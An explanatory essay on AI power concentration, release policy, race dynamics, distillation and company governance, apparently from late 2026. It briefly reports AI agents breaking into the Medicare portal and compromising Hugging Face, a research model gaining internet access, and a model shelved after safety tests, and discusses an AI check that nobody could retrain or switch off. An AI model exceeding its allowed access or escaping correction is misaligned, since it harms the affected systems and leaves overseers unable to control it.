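| Several providers compete | Another provider | Each model's answers | Each provider, or a government with authority over all of them |
| Developers publish open-weight models | Any sufficiently powerful computer | The parameters too | Nobody, once users have copies |

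Open-weight release gives users the most independence. They can keep a downloaded model that a government wants to suppress, whether they are dissidents under a hostile government or criminals under a responsible one. Most people still depend on whoever sells the chips and runs the data centres.

### Putting defence first

Buterin accepts that spreading dangerous tools can go badly. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that do more to protect than to harm, and preferring those that need no central authority. He thinks decentralisation depends on defence. Where attacking is easy, he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest, or a protector who takes charge and never leaves.

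He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. A software update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus, and open-source instructions will let any modern medical facility make a vaccine within weeks. Air filters have already slowed the spread. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to shrink the outbreak. It ends after two months without anyone having to order a lockdown.

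For AI, a similar approach would include securing the world's software before attackers get better tools. Buterin suggests making owners liable if an AI hacks into their equipment and uses it in a catastrophic attack, so that everyone who runs a server has a reason to protect it. He would also extend liability to AI's users, who decide what it does, and to the companies that build and offer it, which can afford to pay. He prefers this to detailed regulation, which tends to go out of date as technology changes. But he admits that liability would not restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence.

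The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI safety, who told him that his programme might work over half a century, but that AGI could be three years away and superintelligence another three. He replied that if liability proved too weak, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed a permission every week. The permission would cover every machine or none, so the signatories could not favour their friends, but they could still halt almost all large-scale AI. Buterin distrusts small groups with great powers, so his willingness to create one suggests that dispersal and defence might not be enough if superintelligence arrives soon.

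### A constitution for four kinds of actor

Another version of the idea would divide power by law, as constitutions do, instead of leaving the balance to markets and technology. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) count some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor alongside people, the state and enterprises, without claiming that they are conscious or have rights. An AI system counts as an actor if others must organise their behaviour around it, they treat its outputs as decisions, and they cannot easily bypass it. One of their examples is a fraud-detection system whose warning leads a bank to freeze a customer's account.

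Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors also distinguish five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what counts as knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. Mapping who has which kind can expose a concentration that a count of competitors would miss. For example, a country might have ten AI providers while its police, courts and schools all rely on the same one. To counter such concentration, they propose checks and balances among the four actors, drawing on the separation of powers and federalism.

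An AI system treated as a separate holder of power would be a poor check on the company that develops it, because the company can retrain it or switch it off. A court, by contrast, can restrain a president partly because the president cannot rewrite the judges' opinions overnight. If nobody could retrain the AI system or switch it off, it might be an effective check, but people would have lost control of it. The scheme also assumes a liberal democracy, as its designers acknowledge, so it offers little guidance on how China would restrain its own developers.

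According to *The concentration of power in AI labs*, the writer Alex Chalmers thinks decentralisation works only within a framework that sets boundaries and can intervene when things go wrong. If he is right, supporters of dispersal still need an institution with the power to intervene, and still face the questions about its legitimacy that they had hoped to avoid.

### When a balance of power works

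Nuclear deterrence, the best-known balance between dangerous rivals, depended on technical details. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), notes that before the mid-1960s American war plans leaned more towards striking first in a crisis. Then both superpowers acquired forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, above all missiles on submarines that nobody could reliably find. Many strategists credit these forces with making the Cold War more stable. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had reason to fear waiting to strike, and the two would have been less safe even if they were equally armed.

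Deterrence also requires the victim to detect the attack and know whom to punish. Australia did not know about the Medicare intrusion until OpenAI reported it. AI might improve detection as well as attack, which is one reason to invest in defence early.

Even perfect detection would not deter someone who doesn't mind being punished. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering in 1933 how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Almost nobody wants to blow up a city, but among billions of people, hundreds probably would. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

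Bostrom's hypothesis is that some future technology will make devastation extremely likely unless the world develops much stronger policing and global governance. He doesn't claim it is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. A general remedy would include real-time surveillance of everyone, which is close to what supporters of dispersal most fear. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether AI will give ordinary people access to something like the easy bomb before good defences exist.

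### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose that each of *n* holders has a probability *p* of misusing a capability in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that all of them behave is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one does not is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Number of holders | Chance of at least one misuse if *p* = 1% | If *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
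| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, each of 100 holders would have to be about a hundredth as likely to misuse AI as a single holder. Better defences have the same effect. If each of the 100 has a 1 per cent chance of misuse, the total risk is 63 per cent, but defences that stop 99 out of every 100 attempts reduce it to about 1 per cent, which illustrates Buterin's case.

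A single misuse matters this much only if it can harm everyone. A model that helps people write spam will certainly have some bad users, but society can tolerate them. Spreading the capability also reduces the risk that one holder will dominate everyone else. If three equal holders each have a 1 per cent chance of wanting to dominate the world, and success takes two of them, the chance of domination is about 0.03 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single unchecked holder. The chance of at least one misuse, however, rises from 1 to 3 per cent. Most of the protection against domination comes from the first few holders. The hundredth adds almost none, but still raises the chance of at least one misuse by about 0.4 percentage points. For the most dangerous capabilities, this favours several holders over one or everybody, provided that those holders really are equal and independent.

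Even well-intentioned holders create a version of this problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes people who all want to serve the common good but estimate the value of an action with random errors. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for the group. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century, and it took only one grazier, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm. In one of the paper's examples, the action is harmful and each person has about a 16 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one. With four such people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

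Open-weight release fits this model well because one developer can act alone and nobody can recall the copies. A developer that wants to publish a powerful model should ask why others with similar models have withheld theirs. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend demanding more evidence of benefit as the number of potential actors grows. Under their assumptions, a lone actor should act on any positive estimate of the benefit, but each of four actors should act only if their estimate exceeds one standard deviation of the estimation error.

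Their broader advice, to conform more to the group's judgement, would discourage useful dissenters as well as reckless publishers. As *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out, they concede that the historical record does not clearly support this advice. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. They believed that secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Supporters of open-weight models now make a similar argument about AI companies.

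The curse also works in reverse. Requiring everyone to agree prevents one party from mistakenly acting alone, but it lets one party mistakenly block the rest, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council. If each of Buterin's three signatories had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing permission in a given year, AI would stop needlessly in about one year out of seven.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

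Anthropic had to decide how widely to share Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave chosen organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in critical software. *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (Scorah and Petras, 2026) counts 12 technology and finance companies, including Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft, and 40 other organisations.

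The argument for giving Mythos only to chosen companies is strong. General release would have given it to attackers on the same day as defenders, who need time to repair software. When one of the chosen companies fixes a flaw in widely used software, the fix also protects people who never had access to Mythos. Scorah and Petras call the decision to warn others laudable, and suspect that more than one rival would simply have released such a model.

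They object that Anthropic's list included no labour union, civil-society group or organisation that works to hold AI companies accountable, although an attack on this scale could affect elections and livelihoods. *AI backlash is brewing* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2026) treats such restricted releases as part of a crisis of "structural legitimacy", because a few people in a few companies control technology that affects everyone. Romero (2026), in *Why You Can't Trust Anthropic Anymore*, complained on behalf of ordinary customers that the "non-democratic era of AI has started". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 later in April, its own chart showed Mythos ahead on all 11 tests that covered both models, but customers could buy only Opus.

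Romero's complaint is weaker, because the delay denied most customers a better coding assistant, while other people could have lost their savings or their medical records if the model had been released immediately. The complaint about who chose the recipients is harder to answer. A bank that Anthropic left out would face the same attackers as its competitors with less preparation, and it had no forum that could make Anthropic explain the choice. A union would have little use for a tool that finds software flaws, but it could help write the criteria for access or sit on a panel that hears appeals. An emergency may justify a company choosing the first recipients alone, but Anthropic had time to let others share in the decision before the next model.

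### Staged and shared access

Anthropic widened access in stages. In June it limited the full Mythos 5 to organisations it had vetted and offered everyone else Fable 5, which Masnick and Gellis (2026) describe as a model of the same class with extra guardrails. Requests about cybersecurity, biology, distillation or AI research went to a weaker model. When Anthropic introduced the 5.2 versions in November, it said organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos. An application process is fairer than an invitation because outsiders can start it, but Anthropic still judges the applicants.

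Bostrom suggests a comparable arrangement for biology, in which governments could leave DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. Scientists would still get their DNA, and the providers could refuse dangerous orders. AI companies already do something similar when they sell access to a model without releasing its parameters.

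With several such providers, users would keep some ability to switch, but a criminal would look for the least careful one. The providers would therefore need a common minimum standard. IHRB proposes shared safety standards, disclosure of risks before release, and independent audits, which would supply part of it. To answer the critics of Glasswing, the providers would also have to publish their access criteria and let someone outside the companies review refusals.

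Controlled access has two weaknesses that open-weight release does not. A government with authority over the providers can cut off access, as the United States did with Fable 5 within days of its release. Controlled access also stops working once another developer publishes an equally capable model, so the benefit of withholding Mythos depended on how quickly others could match it.

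## Would less responsible actors fill the gap?

The displacement argument depends mainly on the claim that less responsible actors would fill the gap if a careful developer stopped. Whether they would is a question of fact, as was how long Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview's abilities out of other hands. Testing the claim means finding out who is next in line, how far behind they are, and whether they could catch up without a leader to learn from. The last question gets the least attention, although its answer could reverse the conclusion.

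### Who is next in line

If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI and Google would take its place almost at once. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capability index, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied Anthropic's for the record score. It is less certain that they would act less responsibly than Anthropic. OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal and, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic rather than contribute to the race, said neither company was "acting responsibly".

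If every American developer stopped, Chinese firms would be next in line, and some evidence suggests they take less care. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The test does not directly compare the two countries' safeguards, because the testers had switched off the American ones to measure what the models could do. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it, but such models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

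### How far behind they are

Researchers usually estimate a lag by counting the months between the release of a follower's current model and the release of the first leading model that performed as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such estimates. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model, which lets it combine different benchmarks. Its British counterpart, AISI, has published an estimate for cyber skills alone. The most recent figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, though it is partly a projection.

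| Source and date | Who trails whom | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models behind the best of all | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models behind the best closed ones | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the best American models | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Best open-weight model, cyber skills only | 4 to 7 months |
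| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, cyber skills only | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese models behind American ones | 3 to 6 months in September, perhaps rising to 9 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of which were private, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. It nearly matched the leading models in mathematics, but solved only 46 per cent of a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 79 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Overall, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times V4 Pro's.

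The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that an independent index showed a steady gap while CAISI found a widening one. The suspicion is fair, but CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had the results. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, also found that open models lag by eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, which suggests that they do better on tests their developers can prepare for.

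Percentages can mislead even more. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3 per cent in October, because DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 on a benchmark where Anthropic's scored 83.4. On the broader index that Tom's Hardware quotes, the best Chinese model scored 47 in November and the best American one 65. Converting either gap into months requires knowing how fast scores rise.

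The lag also shrinks when a follower releases a model and grows when a leader does. Before July, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. After Kimi K3 came out that month, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*. The model ranked third in the world at the time. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Comparisons of public models also leave out those that companies haven't released, and OpenAI has had at least one that was stronger than anything it was selling.

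A lag of four to nine months is a reasonable summary for late 2026, and the upper half of that range is more plausible for the skills that worry governments most. In the joint test, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, while the American models averaged 20.

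A model that trails the leaders can still do harm. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. The risk from criminals depends on what the trailing model can do in absolute terms, while the size of the gap matters more for the risk that one country will dominate another.

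### What followers take from leaders

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of building their models largely by distilling American ones. The agencies' report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk, sharing them among teams, and routing requests through a grey market of intermediaries to get round geographic restrictions. The agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and that distillation was the core of their strategy.

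Moonshot allegedly used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July, about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Five weeks is too short to train most of a frontier model, so Fable 5's answers could only have contributed to the last stages. If the allegation is true, Moonshot still benefited from Anthropic's research within weeks.

The advisory has weaknesses as evidence. It alleges that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns but, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, not that the government directed them. Some of the dates also can't be right. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI dates those models to August and September 2025. This may only be careless drafting, but the agencies also published no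 measurement of how much the copied answers improved any model, and the argument depends on the size of that improvement.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique used everywhere and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). This is a better response to the charge of wrongdoing than to the charge of dependence.

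Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an investigation that appeared in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one example of distillation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and made 10,750 training examples for a model from Alibaba. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

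Events in the autumn provided a rough test. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and Tom's Hardware expects the lag to grow. But Washington was also closing the loopholes through which Chinese firms had rented advanced chips in other Asian countries, so if the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

Stealing a model's weights, its trained parameters, would close the gap at once, because the thief would then need only the hardware to run it. Public evidence of such theft is thinner. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for taking AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), but those secrets were not a trained model. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood warned that methods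 of taking American AI tend to escalate towards operations with substantial backing from China's security services. RAND doubts whether companies can keep such services out, which makes the risk credible but doesn't show that anyone has stolen a model this way.

### What a halt would change

Suppose that Chinese developers are *L* months behind and that American developers stop. If the Chinese can go on at a fraction *f* of their previous speed without new American models to learn from, they reach today's frontier after

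*L* / *f* months.

If the Americans stop, the Chinese, who are eight months behind, would reach today's frontier in eight months if they are fully independent (*f* = 1), 16 if they slow to half speed, and 32 if they slow to a quarter. If the Americans carry on, the Chinese reach it in about eight months anyway. Stopping would therefore not delay less careful developers in getting a dangerous model if they are fully independent, and the displacement argument is right in that case. If they slow to a quarter of their old speed, stopping would delay them by two years.

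The displacement argument gets weaker the more the followers rely on distillation. When the leader advances, it also helps its followers advance, so it may create part of the threat it cites as its reason for advancing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not, in remarks reported by Axios. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Dallas on 8 September that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If the second statement is true, the United States would seem to risk only the size of its lead by pausing. He could reply that China might catch up by copying and then overtake by its own efforts. That is possible, but it would contradict his claim that the Chinese can never get ahead.

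Followers' dependence on leaders does not make a strong case for Anthropic stopping alone. Moonshot could distil GPT-6.2 Astra instead, so *f* would hardly fall unless the other American leaders stopped too. Dependence also does not show that stopping is the best response, since a leader could try to cut its followers off, as Amodei proposes, and keep working behind better defences. But customers have to see a model's answers, so a company cannot completely hide a model that it sells widely.

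### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how careful the winner would be if several teams raced to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI does not cause a disaster is equal to the winner's *s*.

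A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The leader is secure only while the second figure is at least as large, which means that it can afford a safety level of no more than

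*s* = Δ / *e*

or 1 if that is lower. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity reduces it to 40 per cent, exactly as doubling the lead would.

The other quantities in the model are the number of teams, the range of capability and how much the teams know. Solving it for some invented values, with capabilities spread evenly at random over the range, gives these risks of disaster:

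| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of capability *μ* | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 45% |

In this model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them raises the danger. A wide range of capability lowers it, because skill then decides most races and a team gains little by cutting corners. Surprisingly, information about capability also raises the danger. Two teams that learn they are nearly level have a strong reason to skimp on safety, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands skimps less. Public league tables of AI models may be doing some harm in this way. However, the result covers only information about capability, and learning that a rival is keeping its precautions could have the opposite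 effect.

This model matters to the displacement argument because the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the *nearest* rival. Amodei wants to keep China well behind so that America has time to be careful. But in this model, a nine-month lead over Moonshot doesn't let Anthropic be any more careful while OpenAI is level with it. Adding another careful company also tends to narrow the gap between the leading companies, which is one source of the harm from racing in the break-even calculation.

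The model's predictions about the direction of each effect are more credible than its predictions about size. Taken literally, it implies that tied companies would take no precautions, but Anthropic and OpenAI clearly take some. Real companies also answer to customers, employees and courts, and they compete over a series of AI models rather than a single prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on it, points out that the model also simplifies by assuming a disaster hurts every competitor equally.

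### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The teams in that model cannot make agreements. Whether an agreement would help depends on what each side would do if it were sure the other would slow down. Many people assume that each would still race, which would make the contest a prisoner's dilemma. In the tables below, each pair lists country A's payoff first and country B's second. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

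| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Countries A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so they end up with a payoff of 2 each, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Trust does not help, because a country that was certain its rival would hold back would still do better by racing. Only a penalty for racing would change the outcome.

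Landemore and Tang think the contest is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at their post, but if any one of them leaves to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal, the stag escapes. Here the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

| Stag hunt | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
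| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A should still race. But if B paces, A now prefers to pace too, because a lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. With these numbers, A should pace whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to pace. Assurance that the other side will pace can therefore end this race without a world government to punish anyone. Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes.

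They also describe a race among companies within a race between the United States and China. American companies resist binding rules by arguing that China would win, so an agreement between the two governments would remove the companies' best excuse.

Researchers disagree about which payoff table is right. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, haste adds to the danger, and racing makes an opponent more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. By contrast, in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear of coming second destroys the value of waiting. Players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, since its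 size need not deter a player who expects the other to cause it anyway.

Even in a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, an agreement is more likely to fail as the number of developers grows, just as a dangerous capability is more likely to be misused when more actors hold it. If ten developers each had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping to an agreement, all ten would keep to it only about 60 per cent of the time. Karnofsky's opinion is that too many developers simply want to race, which implies that some would do so even if they expected the others to cooperate.

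### The replies to Amodei

The reactions to Amodei's call for pacing on 12 September 2026 are some evidence of what people in the industry want. Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise to admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked Washington to support an international slowdown. One would expect these replies from people who want everyone to slow down together but doubt that the others will. A company that intended to carry on and wanted a good reputation would also write them, since agreeing in public requires almost no sacrifice, though admitting evaluators requires a little more.

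Trump's answer, that whoever wins AI wins, fits the prisoner's dilemma because it describes a prize he would want even if China held back. Bessent's reason for not pausing was that the Chinese would not pause, which could also fit a stag hunt, in which each side cooperates only if it expects the other to. The suspicion in China's *Global Times* that the proposal served American dominance had some basis, because Amodei did propose to keep China behind, and a country has little reason to cooperate when the other side has said it will take most of the gains.

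Both governments have since moved slightly toward cooperation. After a summit later that month, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. The incident channel could become part of an assurance mechanism, but it does not let either side check how fast the other is developing AI.

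### When OpenAI paused

OpenAI has twice paused some of its AI development, which is risky according to the displacement argument. After the Hugging Face breach, it announced on 18 August 2026 that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes this second pause.

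Rivals do not appear to have gained any advantage. Anthropic took the lead on Epoch AI's index on 9 November with a score of 174, against 169 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI had roughly drawn level by 17 November. That was less than seven weeks after the second pause ended, and OpenAI had meanwhile shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour in safety tests.

But the pauses were too short to prove much. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it would rise about 0.4 points in eleven days and about one point over both pauses combined. The margin of error on a single model's score is often several points, so an effect of the expected size would be undetectable. The second pause does show that a leading company can stop frontier training for eleven days without dropping out of the race. We can learn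 little from it about a pause of six months, which is roughly the time China would need to catch up.

### Limits that competitors agree on

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass one only by showing it had adequate safeguards. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

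The agreement needs a metric, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is a single number that an outsider with access to the model could calculate, so each party to the agreement, like each hunter in the stag hunt, could check whether the others were still cooperating.

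Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. He did not object to having a measure, but argued that this one misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit for predicting text could go on making its model better at pursuing goals, so the danger might grow even if companies kept to the limit. Still, two direct competitors exchanged figures on the measure within a week, which is modest evidence for the stag hunt.

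American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, is an obstacle even if they find a better measure. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

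Their caution is understandable, because a cartel would also want an agreement to hold back better products, and customers would struggle to tell the difference. But the threat of damages lowers the payoff from slowing down together and leaves the payoff from racing unchanged, which could turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Each company remains free to slow down alone. Guidance might be enough for sharing test results and safety methods, but probably not for a binding limit on capability, which companies would want a law or a court to protect.

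### The German bomb

The scientists of the Manhattan Project had more reason than anyone in AI today to fear a worse actor, and far less information about their rival's progress. Scientists in Germany had discovered nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg still worked there. But the German army gave up its leading role in nuclear research in 1942, after concluding that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. When Germany surrendered, its physicists had still not built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had done in Chicago in December 1942.

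An Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 that showed how little the Germans had achieved. The Americans tested their first bomb eight months later. Rotblat, who resigned at the end of 1944, is the only scientist known to have quit the project for reasons of conscience. He later recalled that many colleagues said they stayed because they wanted to see whether the physics would work. Others told him they hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers.

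Today's AI developers have much better reason to believe that a rival is close behind than the developers of the atomic bomb had in 1944, because Chinese companies publish capable models every few months and outsiders can test them. The atomic precedent is more worrying because it suggests that a rival's progress can depend on the leader's own work. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence from inside Los Alamos. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

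## Do companies' checks on themselves hold under pressure?

The displacement argument favours a careful company only while it stays careful. Joining the race does less good if the company is riskier than it thought, and it can become riskier after it joins. Rivals, investors and employees with shares give it reasons to become less careful. OpenAI and Anthropic foresaw this, and both gave people with no duty to investors some power over their managers. OpenAI's arrangement broke down publicly in 2023. Anthropic's has not faced a comparable crisis, but since November 2026 it has had to function in a publicly listed company.

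### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a company that could take investment, capped the investors' returns and put the company under the nonprofit's board. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and no shareholder could outvote them.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The employee revolt and pressure from investors brought Altman back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The directors still had all their legal powers, but OpenAI would have had almost no staff if the employees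 had carried out their threat.

An independent review later found that the board dismissed the chief executive because trust had broken down, not because of concern about safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence that investors would override a safety warning. The directors gave the staff almost no reasons for the dismissal, so the episode better supports the conclusion that a board cannot remove a popular chief executive unless the staff accept its reasons.

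In October 2025 OpenAI made its commercial side a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of it but can appoint and remove every director. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that power and lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The memorandum gives the attorney general, an elected official outside OpenAI, a written agreement to hold the company to.

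Normally, though, an internal group assesses each model, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee has to overrule that decision. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

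Staff could revolt again under the new structure. But stopping one release would probably anger them less than Altman's dismissal did, because they would keep their leader and most of their wealth.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

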